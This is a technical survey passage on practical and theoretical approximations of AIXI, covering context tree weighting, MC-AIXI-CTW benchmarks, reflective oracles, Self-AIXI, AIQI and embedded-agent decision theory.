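Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, predicts each bit from the bits just before it. The number of earlier bits used can vary. For example, a predictor might use the last bit, and the one before it only if the last bit was a 0. We can draw such a rule as a tree that branches on the last bit, then on the bit before that, and so on down to a maximum depth D. Each leaf stands for one context and counts the bits that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, the leaf's estimate of the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1).

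At depth two there are five possible trees. One ignores the past, and the other four branch on the last bit and then branch again on neither side, one side or both. The method averages over all five with weights that favour small trees, giving ½ to the tree that ignores the past and ⅛ to each of the others.

The program doesn't store the five trees separately. It keeps one full tree with counts at every node, and calculates a weighted probability for each node n from the bottom up:

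$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n_0)\,P_w(n_1).$$

Here $P_{\text{count}}(n)$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to the bits seen at $n$, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the two branches below $n$. The formula gives half the weight to trees that stop at $n$ and half to trees that branch there. At the bottom of the tree, $P_w$ equals $P_{\text{count}}$.

Take the history 1001, and set aside the first two bits as a starting context. The third bit, a 0, follows 10, so it changes the counts at three nodes: "any context", "last bit 0" and "last two bits 10". The fourth bit, a 1, follows 00 and changes "any context", "last bit 0" and "last two bits 00". The tree then looks like this:

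| Node | Bits seen there | $P_{\text{count}}$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two bits 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last two bits 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Last bit 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Last bit 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Any context | 0, 1 | 1/8 | 5/32 |

The last figure, 5/32, exactly equals the weighted average of the probabilities under the five trees, but each new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on a single path. At depth 32 the path has 33 nodes, while the number of trees in the average has about 760 million digits. This is possible because the trees share branches, so one calculation can be used for every tree that contains a given branch, whereas programs in general don't divide into shared parts like this.

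The mixture learns short patterns quickly. Suppose it has predicted 20 bits of 0 1 0 1 …, the sequence that a predictor cannot learn by only counting ones. The four trees that branch on the last bit now have 184,756 times the combined weight of the tree that ignores it, and the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of about 95%. Patterns that reach further back can be much harder to learn. If only the bit 20 places back matters and the bits in between are random, a tree must still branch on all the bits in between, which gives it about a million leaves that each need their own data.

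To use this method in an agent, Veness and colleagues write actions, observations and rewards as bits. The action bits become part of the context, but the trees don't predict them, since the agent chooses its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter conference version, uses one context tree for all percept bits. The journal version uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept, so a bit of the reward never shares counts with a bit of the observation.

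### One simulated future

One of the test tasks is a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves and two possible rewards. An exhaustive search 12 steps ahead would check 8¹², or about 69 billion, futures. MC-AIXI-CTW samples a few hundred and concentrates on the actions that look best so far.

The search builds a tree of imagined histories. For each action a after a history h, it records the average total reward V̂(ha) of the simulations that took this action, and their number T(ha). It selects the action with the highest value of

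$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where m is the number of steps left to simulate, α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and T(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant C sets the balance.

Suppose the agent has a left and a right button, looks ten steps ahead and can receive rewards from 0 to 1, with C = 1. Of 100 simulations so far, 80 began with left and earned 5 on average, while 20 began with right and earned 4.6. Left scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, and right scores 0.46 + 0.48 = 0.94, so the next simulation begins with right.

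The context trees then generate a percept, drawing each bit at random from their predicted probabilities. If this percept came up at this point in an earlier simulation, the search applies the formula again and goes one step deeper. If the percept is new, the search adds a node for it and completes the remaining nine steps with random actions. If the whole simulation earns 7, the average for right rises to (20 × 4.6 + 7)/21, or about 4.71, and the next simulation starts. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

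During a simulation, the context trees also learn from the imagined percepts, and the program reverses these updates afterwards. Because the trees learn during the simulation, the search can value an action for what the agent would find out by taking it, as AIXI does, but it counts only benefits that arrive before the simulation ends. In the earlier example of worlds A and B, trying the right button was worthwhile only with more than four steps left, and MC-AIXI-CTW looked two steps ahead in one task and four in several others. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions, nearly all the time at the start of training and less often later.

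### Eight small tasks and Pac-Man

The agent did not know the rules of any task. In the tiger task, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. Opening the gold door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and is accurate 85% of the time. In the extended version, the agent must listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. The rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it. Kuhn poker uses three cards and one possible bet, and the best possible average reward against this opponent's equilibrium strategy is 1/18, or about 0.056.

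The table gives the resources that MC-AIXI-CTW needed to play optimally or nearly so, and its average reward over 5,000 steps without random exploration. The last column shows the results of a simpler planner that used the same learned model and the same number of simulations but did not build a search tree.

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward | Without a search tree |
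|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
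| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The search tree made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, which requires several actions in the right order. Veness and colleagues think that an accurate model mattered more than multi-step planning in most of these tasks, so the results are better evidence for context trees than for the search. The agent also needed a lot of experience for such small problems. It took five million steps to learn to play Kuhn poker optimally, although the game has only three cards.

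Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW's learning curves with those of two other agents. U-Tree, from 1996, uses statistical tests to sort histories into states. Active-LZ, from 2010, predicts with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight tasks. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW, and it could not play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it has to go through every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its tests were so slow that it completed only about 50,000 steps in two days. The comparison is somewhat limited because Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree, as no public one existed, and because both other agents choose actions without a search, which takes less computing time per move on small tasks.

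The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. At each step, the agent received only 16 bits of information about the 17 × 17 maze: nearby walls, ghosts and food in direct line of sight, whether it could smell food, and whether a power pill was active. With 500 simulations per move, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Each step takes 26 bits to record, so the agent's 96-bit context covered fewer than four steps, which may explain the trouble in corridors. Its score rose with more experience and with more simulations, but nobody knows the best possible score, and the paper reports no other agent's results on this task.

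### Which guarantees survive

AIXI's predictions converge in every computable world. Those of MC-AIXI-CTW converge if the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, in a way that never changes, and the context is long enough to cover them. For each predicted bit, the extra log loss is at most about

$$\Gamma+L\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{n}{L}+1\right)$$

after n steps, where L is the number of leaves in the tree that describes the world and Γ is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. With ten leaves and a million steps, this is about 112 bits. Solomonoff's predictor has a fixed limit on its loss, while this one grows slowly, because each leaf has to keep refining its estimate of a probability. The average error per step still goes to zero.

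Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible average in these worlds, provided that no mistake is permanent. They concede that the argument is not fully rigorous. It also assumes that the agent plans over its whole remaining life with as many simulations as it needs, but the agent in the experiments planned at most 12 steps ahead.

The guarantees do not apply to worlds outside this class. Suppose a task shows the agent a new code each time and requires it to repeat the code 100 steps later. By then the code has left the 96-bit context, so the agent cannot learn the task however long it trains. AIXI could handle this task because some short program stores the code. AIXI's claim to the highest Legg–Hutter score also does not carry over to MC-AIXI-CTW. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images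 or sound.

### The AIQ test

Since theory no longer guarantees the agent's score, one can try to measure it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimate Legg–Hutter intelligence by sampling. They generate programs by coin tosses, as in the universal prior, and run each one as an environment. Because this sampling favours simple environments, they can take a plain average of the agent's rewards without calculating Kolmogorov complexity. They call this average the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

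Their reference machine runs a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight instructions. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. This removes programs that never stop, but it also excludes slow environments. They run each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards flipped, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

In episodes of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI-CTW outperformed three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience) and a simple agent that tracks the average reward of each action. It lost this lead in shorter episodes because its more complex model takes longer to learn. More simulations per move raised its score, while lengthening the context seemed to stop helping at about eight bits, although the error bars were too wide to confirm this.

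The earlier results about badly chosen machines show that a test like this could rank agents absurdly. Legg and Veness found no such problem when they changed the number of symbols, the order of the outputs or the time limit. But these were small changes to one machine, so other machines still need to be tested.

### Choosing what to remember

A context made of the most recent bits is a poor fit for many problems. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, build the context from answers to yes-or-no questions about the history, an idea Veness and colleagues had suggested. A question can refer to something that happened long ago, or summarise many observations, without the tree branching on everything in between. The agent can still average over all the trees by updating one path.

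They tested the agent on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, connected as in a real email network. At each step the agent could do nothing, quarantine some of the best-connected people or vaccinate them. It started with 1,489 candidate questions, such as whether the observed infection rate was above some level, and selected a small set that helped predict rewards. It learned to quarantine almost constantly when vaccines were weak and to rely mostly on vaccination when they were strong. Two older methods given the same candidate questions did not improve.

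The choice of questions strongly affected the agent's performance. When a standard statistical method selected them, the agent's reward did not improve and even fell. Even with the better selection, the agent didn't learn that vaccinating someone more than twice has no further effect, because none of the questions isolated this fact. Yang-Zhao and colleagues write that whether anyone can build a good practical approximation of AIXI remains an open problem.

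*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that lets a person add new models while it runs. Each model's weight falls according to how badly it predicts the rewards. A new model starts as if its past predictions had been exactly as good as the agent's own, so it can gain influence quickly. Old models can drop out when memory runs short. In experiments that included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to useful new models.

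This agent plans differently from AIXI. It estimates an action's value under each model, assuming it will follow that model's own policy afterwards, and averages the estimates. Suppose the models are worlds A and B from the two-button example, each with its own best policy. With n steps left, the average is 0.6n − 0.1 for left and 0.6n − 0.4 for right, so the agent presses left however much time remains. The estimates assume that, from the next step onward, the agent will know which model is right, so it has no reason to give up reward to find out and would need some other reason to explore.

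### Present use

Today's leading AI systems use neural networks and work on problems much harder than these tasks, so the 2011 scores are mainly of historical interest. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, most practical reinforcement learning doesn't use a model of the environment. Researchers still use MC-AIXI-CTW as a baseline, and the same paper compared its agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the original tasks.

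*Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) describes Infotheory, an open-source library whose version of MC-AIXI-CTW runs 70 to 140 times as fast as a common Python version and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as one in C++. The extra speed did not make the agent play better. Over 18 trials, its reward was below both other versions in six, above both in five and between them in seven. Infotheory also runs in a web browser and lets users replace the context trees with other predictors, including small language models.

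Context tree weighting has uses outside AIXI research. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses it to evaluate machine-generated text, with a 20-bit context and counts that stay fixed during scoring. The R package *bacontrees* (2026) provides tools for context-tree methods.

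## AIXI variants that can model themselves

AIXI assigns probability only to worlds that a program can generate. No program can generate AIXI's own behaviour, so none of these worlds can contain AIXI or an exact copy of it. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, each assigns zero probability to its true environment, so the theorems about learning that environment don't apply to either of them.

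AIXI has another problem besides computability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI dualistic because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating the player. A real agent is embedded, meaning that the computation that produces its decisions happens inside the world it acts in.

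### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky argued that both AIXI and AIXItl would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what ..." (quoted in *Anvil Problem*). Every world program in AIXI's mixture takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts, and nothing that happens inside the program can change how the agent calculates its next action. The same is true of AIXItl, which is computable, so the problem comes from the separation between agent and world rather than from uncomputability.

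*The Problem with AIXI* argues that giving AIXI more information about its hardware would not help. AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells and still be certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. Punishing it after an anvil has landed on it would be too late, so Hutter suggests having a person watch the agent and lower its rewards as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. Pain sensors could do the same automatically. This might teach AIXI to leave anvils alone, but someone would have to foresee each kind of danger or hope that AIXI generalises from the examples.

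The argument shows that AIXI cannot represent a certain fact, but not that it will drop the anvil. AIXI can consider a world in which the robot stops responding once the anvil has fallen, or one in which the percepts end, which has the same value as a reward of 0 forever. Either hypothesis predicts the consequences correctly. If AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 per step without dropping the anvil and gives such worlds a probability of 10%, it will drop the anvil only if it expects more than about 0.56 per step in the other 90% of cases. It explores only when doing so increases its expected reward. Evidence that would give these worlds enough weight is hard to get, because an agent can't learn from its own destruction.

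Engineers could provide some evidence by tampering with the hardware in a small, reversible way, such as swapping the robot's left and right commands for a minute. What AIXI learns from this depends on what it records. If its history contains the swapped actions, AIXI treats them as if someone else had chosen them and learns nothing from them about its own hardware. But AIXI can work out from its percepts which actions it would have chosen. A version that puts those actions in its history instead will find that its commands had the wrong effects during that minute, and will look for a program that explains when this happens.

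If the interference follows a computable rule, this version provably does exactly as well as an ordinary AIXI in a world that scrambles its actions by the same rule. Once it has learned that touching the processor scrambles its commands, it has reason to expect that crushing the processor would scramble them permanently. The proof assumes that the agent otherwise calculates its actions perfectly, but a real approximation makes mistakes and might interpret its past mistakes as tampering.

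### One sequence for actions and percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to let the same program generate both its actions and its percepts. In a forum post, Wyeth (2025) reports finding no solid formal proof for the usual assumption that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, then chooses the action with the best expected consequences given that the action occurs.

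For AIXI, choosing an action doesn't change the weights of the world programs. For joint AIXI it does, because each program also predicts the actions. After history h and action a, program i has weight

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)},$$

where $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that the program gives to the whole sequence so far, $w_i$ is its prior weight, and $\xi_U$ is the mixture of all the programs.

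Suppose two programs have equal weight. One predicts that the agent will press left with probability 0.9, and gives a reward of 1 whichever button the agent presses. The other predicts left with probability 0.1 and never gives a reward. AIXI would be indifferent between the buttons, because neither program lets the button affect the reward. Joint AIXI presses left, because it calculates that pressing left raises the first program's weight to 0.9 and pressing right lowers it to 0.1, which makes the expected reward 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.

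Joint AIXI is also uncomputable, so no program in its mixture generates its actions, and the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what it would learn if an adversary chose the actions. In their test environment, each action is 0 or 1 and each percept repeats it. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1. AIXI's own mixture avoids this problem because it includes the copying environment, which predicts every percept correctly whatever the actions are.

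The failure disappears if we rescale the universal distribution at every step so that its probabilities add up to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. Together, the two results imply that the unscaled agent in the copying environment comes to give almost no probability to the wrong percept. The shortfall must therefore be probability that it gives to no percept at all, which means it keeps assigning some probability to the sequence ending at the next step.

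Neither theorem determines how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The damaging sequences are uncomputable, and joint AIXI may never choose one of them. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to behave well when it selects its own actions, and whether the rescaled version can learn environments that involve chance. They think the rescaled version is unlikely to do so when actions are adversarial. Their paper doesn't treat the anvil problem. It also mentions a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the world's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

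### Reflective oracles

Two agents that try to predict each other can get stuck even if both are computable. If each runs the other's program before it moves, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. Getting the prediction from an outside device instead seems to lead to a contradiction. A program can ask the device whether the program will output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so either answer is wrong.

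Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015, by letting the device answer at random in certain cases. Their reflective oracle takes a program T, an input x and a number p, and answers whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability greater than p. T may toss coins, and may consult the same oracle. If q is the probability that T outputs 1, the oracle must obey

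$$\Pr[\text{yes}]=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }p<q,\\0&\text{if }p>q.\end{cases}$$

If p equals q exactly, it may answer yes with any probability.

Suppose the contrary program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. Always answering no fails in the same way. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at exactly ½ the oracle is allowed to answer at random. If the program asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 30% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

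A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single oracle can do this for all programs at once. Any table of answers determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers would be correct. The theorem shows that at least one table gives the correct answers for the behaviour it produces.

A program can ask about different values of p to find out how likely any other program is to output 1. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so ten questions are enough to find the probability to within about 0.001. A program can also use this method on itself, without running its own code.

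Some programs never output anything. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle picks some q between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every question about T as if T output 1 with probability q. In effect, it divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. This is also why it doesn't solve the halting problem. For a program that outputs 1 if p stops and otherwise runs forever, the oracle answers yes if p stops, but it may also answer yes if p never stops.

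Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can make successive guesses at each of the oracle's answers that eventually settle. Not every reflective oracle is limit computable, and the original proof had not shown that anyone could approximate one.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions without having to detect ties, which make the exact version of AIXI so hard to compute. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a program that outputs "left" with probability

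$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})+1\big).$$

If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, the probability is 0.55. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than ½, the oracle answers yes, and the agent goes left. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer either way, but either answer leads to an equally good action.

Reflective AIXI is the version of AIXI that considers every world that a program with access to the oracle can generate. These programs can also generate the agent's own behaviour, so a world may contain the agent or its equals. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They also see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the theory treats an agent that improves itself.

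### The grain of truth problem

Economists had already faced the problem of mutual prediction. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever and see each other's moves. They proved that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they assign positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

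This is hard to arrange, because the others are also choosing the best strategy given their beliefs. A class of strategies has to be large enough to contain the best response to a mixture of its own members. A small class can meet this requirement in a particular game. For example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let strategy gₜ cooperate until round t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who believes that the opponent will very probably start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy, g₉, is also in the class. The class of all computable strategies is far more interesting, but it does not generally meet the requirement, because the best response to a mixture of all of them may not be computable.

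The strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute form a suitable class. This class includes every computable strategy. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, it also includes an optimal strategy for every lower semicomputable prior over the corresponding worlds, and those worlds may contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Earlier theorems had suggested that nobody would find such a class. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many games no class of strategies can have several natural properties at once. One property is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions that the random one would take with at least some fixed probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class lacks this property. It contains a strategy that queries the oracle at step t about what the t-th program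 on a list would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so for each one there is a step at which the contrary strategy never takes the same action as it does.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another objection in 2001. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player will lose, so both have to randomise. But a rational player has a reason to randomise only when both sides look exactly equally good. If we add a small random number to each payoff, exact equality almost never happens.

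The reflective class avoids this result because it is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued payoffs. The oracle also determines how programs that never stop are completed, which gives it enough freedom to make the values of the two actions exactly equal. The solution depends on this equality. When players care almost only about the next round, they end up playing each side about half the time.

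Players may also not know which game they are playing. Ordinary Bayesian players can then fail to converge because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous, which is the same problem that dogmatic priors cause for AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein instead considered players that use Thompson sampling, and proved that in any computable game, for every ε greater than 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response to the others converges to 1. The players don't need to know the rules, how many other players there are, or even that there are any. Their strategies are limit computable.

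Wyeth and colleagues extended the construction to more than two symbols and gave more complete proofs. They also proved the result for Bayesian players in known repeated games. They say the 2016 paper did not state this result quite correctly and did not prove it.

These theorems give no rate of convergence. Best responses can also still lead to a bad outcome. For example, if both players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma always defect, each is responding optimally to the other.

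The hardest assumption to defend is that all players use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree about programs that never stop. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify the assumption in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind. They think it makes more sense for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world.

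### Self-AIXI: forecasting its own actions

At every step, AIXI works out the best action for every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own future actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as a way to approximate AIXI by learning, without an exhaustive search.

Besides the mixture of environments ξ, Self-AIXI has a mixture of policies ζ. After each action, a policy gains weight if it gave that action a high probability. To evaluate an action a, the agent calculates the reward it expects if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It chooses

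$$a_t\in\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where h is the history and Q is this expected reward. The agent improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. Its future predictions then take the improvement into account, which makes further improvements possible.

For example, say a left door pays 0.5, while a right door leads to a room with a red button that pays 1 and a blue button that pays nothing. The agent knows all this but expects to press red only 40% of the time, so it values the right door at 0.4 and goes left. If it entered the room, it would compare the two buttons and press red. After a few visits, its forecast would rise above 50%, and it would start to choose the right door. AIXI would go right from the start, because it assumes that it will choose well later.

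An agent that always goes left might never find this out, because it never sees what it would do in the room. Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. They excluded such cases by assuming that the agent behaves reasonably after histories it would not itself produce. Nobody had shown that any combination of policies and environments meets this condition. They also assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but they didn't construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle.

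In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee remove the other assumption by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. In the example, the agent then sometimes enters the room, sees itself press red and corrects its forecast. They prove that the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the optimum, where ε depends on how often it acts at random.

Self-AIXI resembles some existing game-playing systems. These search for good moves and train a network to predict the result of the search, then use the network to guide later searches. Wyeth and colleagues regard Self-AIXI as an extreme case of this method that does no search. They also think it arguably describes human planning, since we plan future actions without knowing what strategy we will eventually follow.

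### AIQI: predicting the total reward

Kim and Lee's own agent, the one mentioned earlier that has no model of the world, is called AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". It predicts only how much reward will follow each action. The quantity it predicts is the discounted reward over the next H steps,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\,r_{t+H-1}\big),$$

rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. Here γ is the discount factor, and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. At each step, AIQI does the following:

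1. For each action, use a Bayesian mixture of predictors to calculate the probability of each possible total.
2. Average the totals to get an estimated value for the action.
3. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise pick an action at random.
4. Add the action and the resulting percept to the history.

A reward total over H steps is known only after those steps are over, so the predictor has no totals for the most recent actions. AIQI handles this by rotating through N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. Each mixture receives the complete history of actions and percepts, but only every N-th total. With H = N = 3, the mixture that predicts at step 10 uses the totals for steps 1, 4 and 7. The total for step 7 depends on the rewards from steps 7, 8 and 9, which are all available by step 10.

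Kim and Lee prove that for any ε greater than 0, AIQI can be configured so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions require a random action at most once in 1,000 steps on average, totals rounded to 0.001 or finer, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 mixtures. The theorem gives no bound on how long the agent has to learn first.

The proof starts from the fact that AIQI never stops trying each action occasionally, so its predictions become accurate for all actions. From then on, it nearly always takes the action with the highest value, assuming it behaves as usual afterwards. Changing any single action would therefore not gain it much more than some small amount δ. A better policy could make such a gain at every step, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is at most about 10δ. If δ is small enough, AIQI is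 close to optimal among all policies, although it never plans more than one action.

The predictors also need a grain of truth. The reward that follows an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its predictions. Each mixture must therefore include the correct probabilities of the totals under AIQI's own behaviour, which the mixture influences. AIXI only needs the true environment to be in its class, so dropping the world model makes self-reference a problem even for a single agent. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle. They let each mixture contain every predictor that a program with the oracle can compute, assume that the environment is computable in the same sense, and let AIQI break ties at random. If several AIQI agents play together and all meet the grain-of-truth condition, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

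AIQI does worse than AIXI when it has to learn from someone else's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's example, each episode has several steps. An agent earns 1 if it chooses action 1 at every step, and nothing if it starts with action 1 but later switches. Any other first action earns, say, 0.2 for certain. The data come from a player who, after starting with action 1, keeps choosing it to the end only a tenth of the time. In these data, starting with action 1 earns 0.1 on average, so AIQI prefers the certain 0.2. An agent with a model could learn the rules from the same data and see that it can earn 1 by choosing action 1 at every step. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI can learn to act optimally from another player's data in this way whenever some policy can.

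Kim and Lee tested AIQI with context tree weighting as its predictor and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of that agent's original tasks: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each experiment eight times. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time on all three tasks because it chooses an action without simulating possible futures.

The comparison applies to small computing budgets. MC-AIXI-CTW had 200 simulations per move in the two games and 40 in the grid, where Kim and Lee cut the number to keep the running time manageable. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. Their theorem doesn't cover the version of AIQI they tested. That version used N = H, without the extra mixtures the proof needs, and rounded the totals to ninths or thirteenths. There is also no guarantee that a context tree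 contains the required grain of truth.

### Choices as evidence about other agents

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment, so it can't use its own choices to predict what others will do, even if one of them is a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, combines the two sets of beliefs. Its agents consider whole universes, each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. This resembles joint AIXI, but a reflective oracle ensures that the true universe is among those the agent considers.

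A prior that favours short programs favours universes with similar agents in them. If an agent's code takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies can use the same code twice, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 2,000 bits for them. Each universe with unrelated agents therefore has only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the universe with two copies. There are up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ universes with unrelated agents, one for each possible second agent, so the two kinds can have comparable total weight. If the agents' programs were independent, an exact match would have a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

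If an agent's prior allows for another agent being its copy, experience can quickly show whether it is one. If an unrelated agent would match the first agent's moves half the time, ten matching moves in a row multiply the odds in favour of a copy by 1,024. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They give AI systems built from the same base model as an example of agents that are similar because of how they were created. Agents can also become similar by independently arriving at the same solution to a task.

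This changes what the agent does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Let c be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Then cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth

$$1\cdot c+5\,(1-c)=5-4c,$$

so the agent cooperates if c is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The agents don't need to read each other's source code, as the programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem do.

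The calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents because similarity between agents is a real feature of the world that any accurate model should include. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the same reasoning makes joint AIXI press the left button even though the button does not affect its reward.

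Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be the best response given what the agent believes about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of others. They prove that their agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium.

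The agents can therefore hold lasting false beliefs about actions they never take. Two copies that have always defected against each other will have correctly learned that defection is met with defection. If each also believes that cooperation would be met with defection, neither has a reason to try cooperating, and nothing in their shared history would correct that belief.

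## Neural networks as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor

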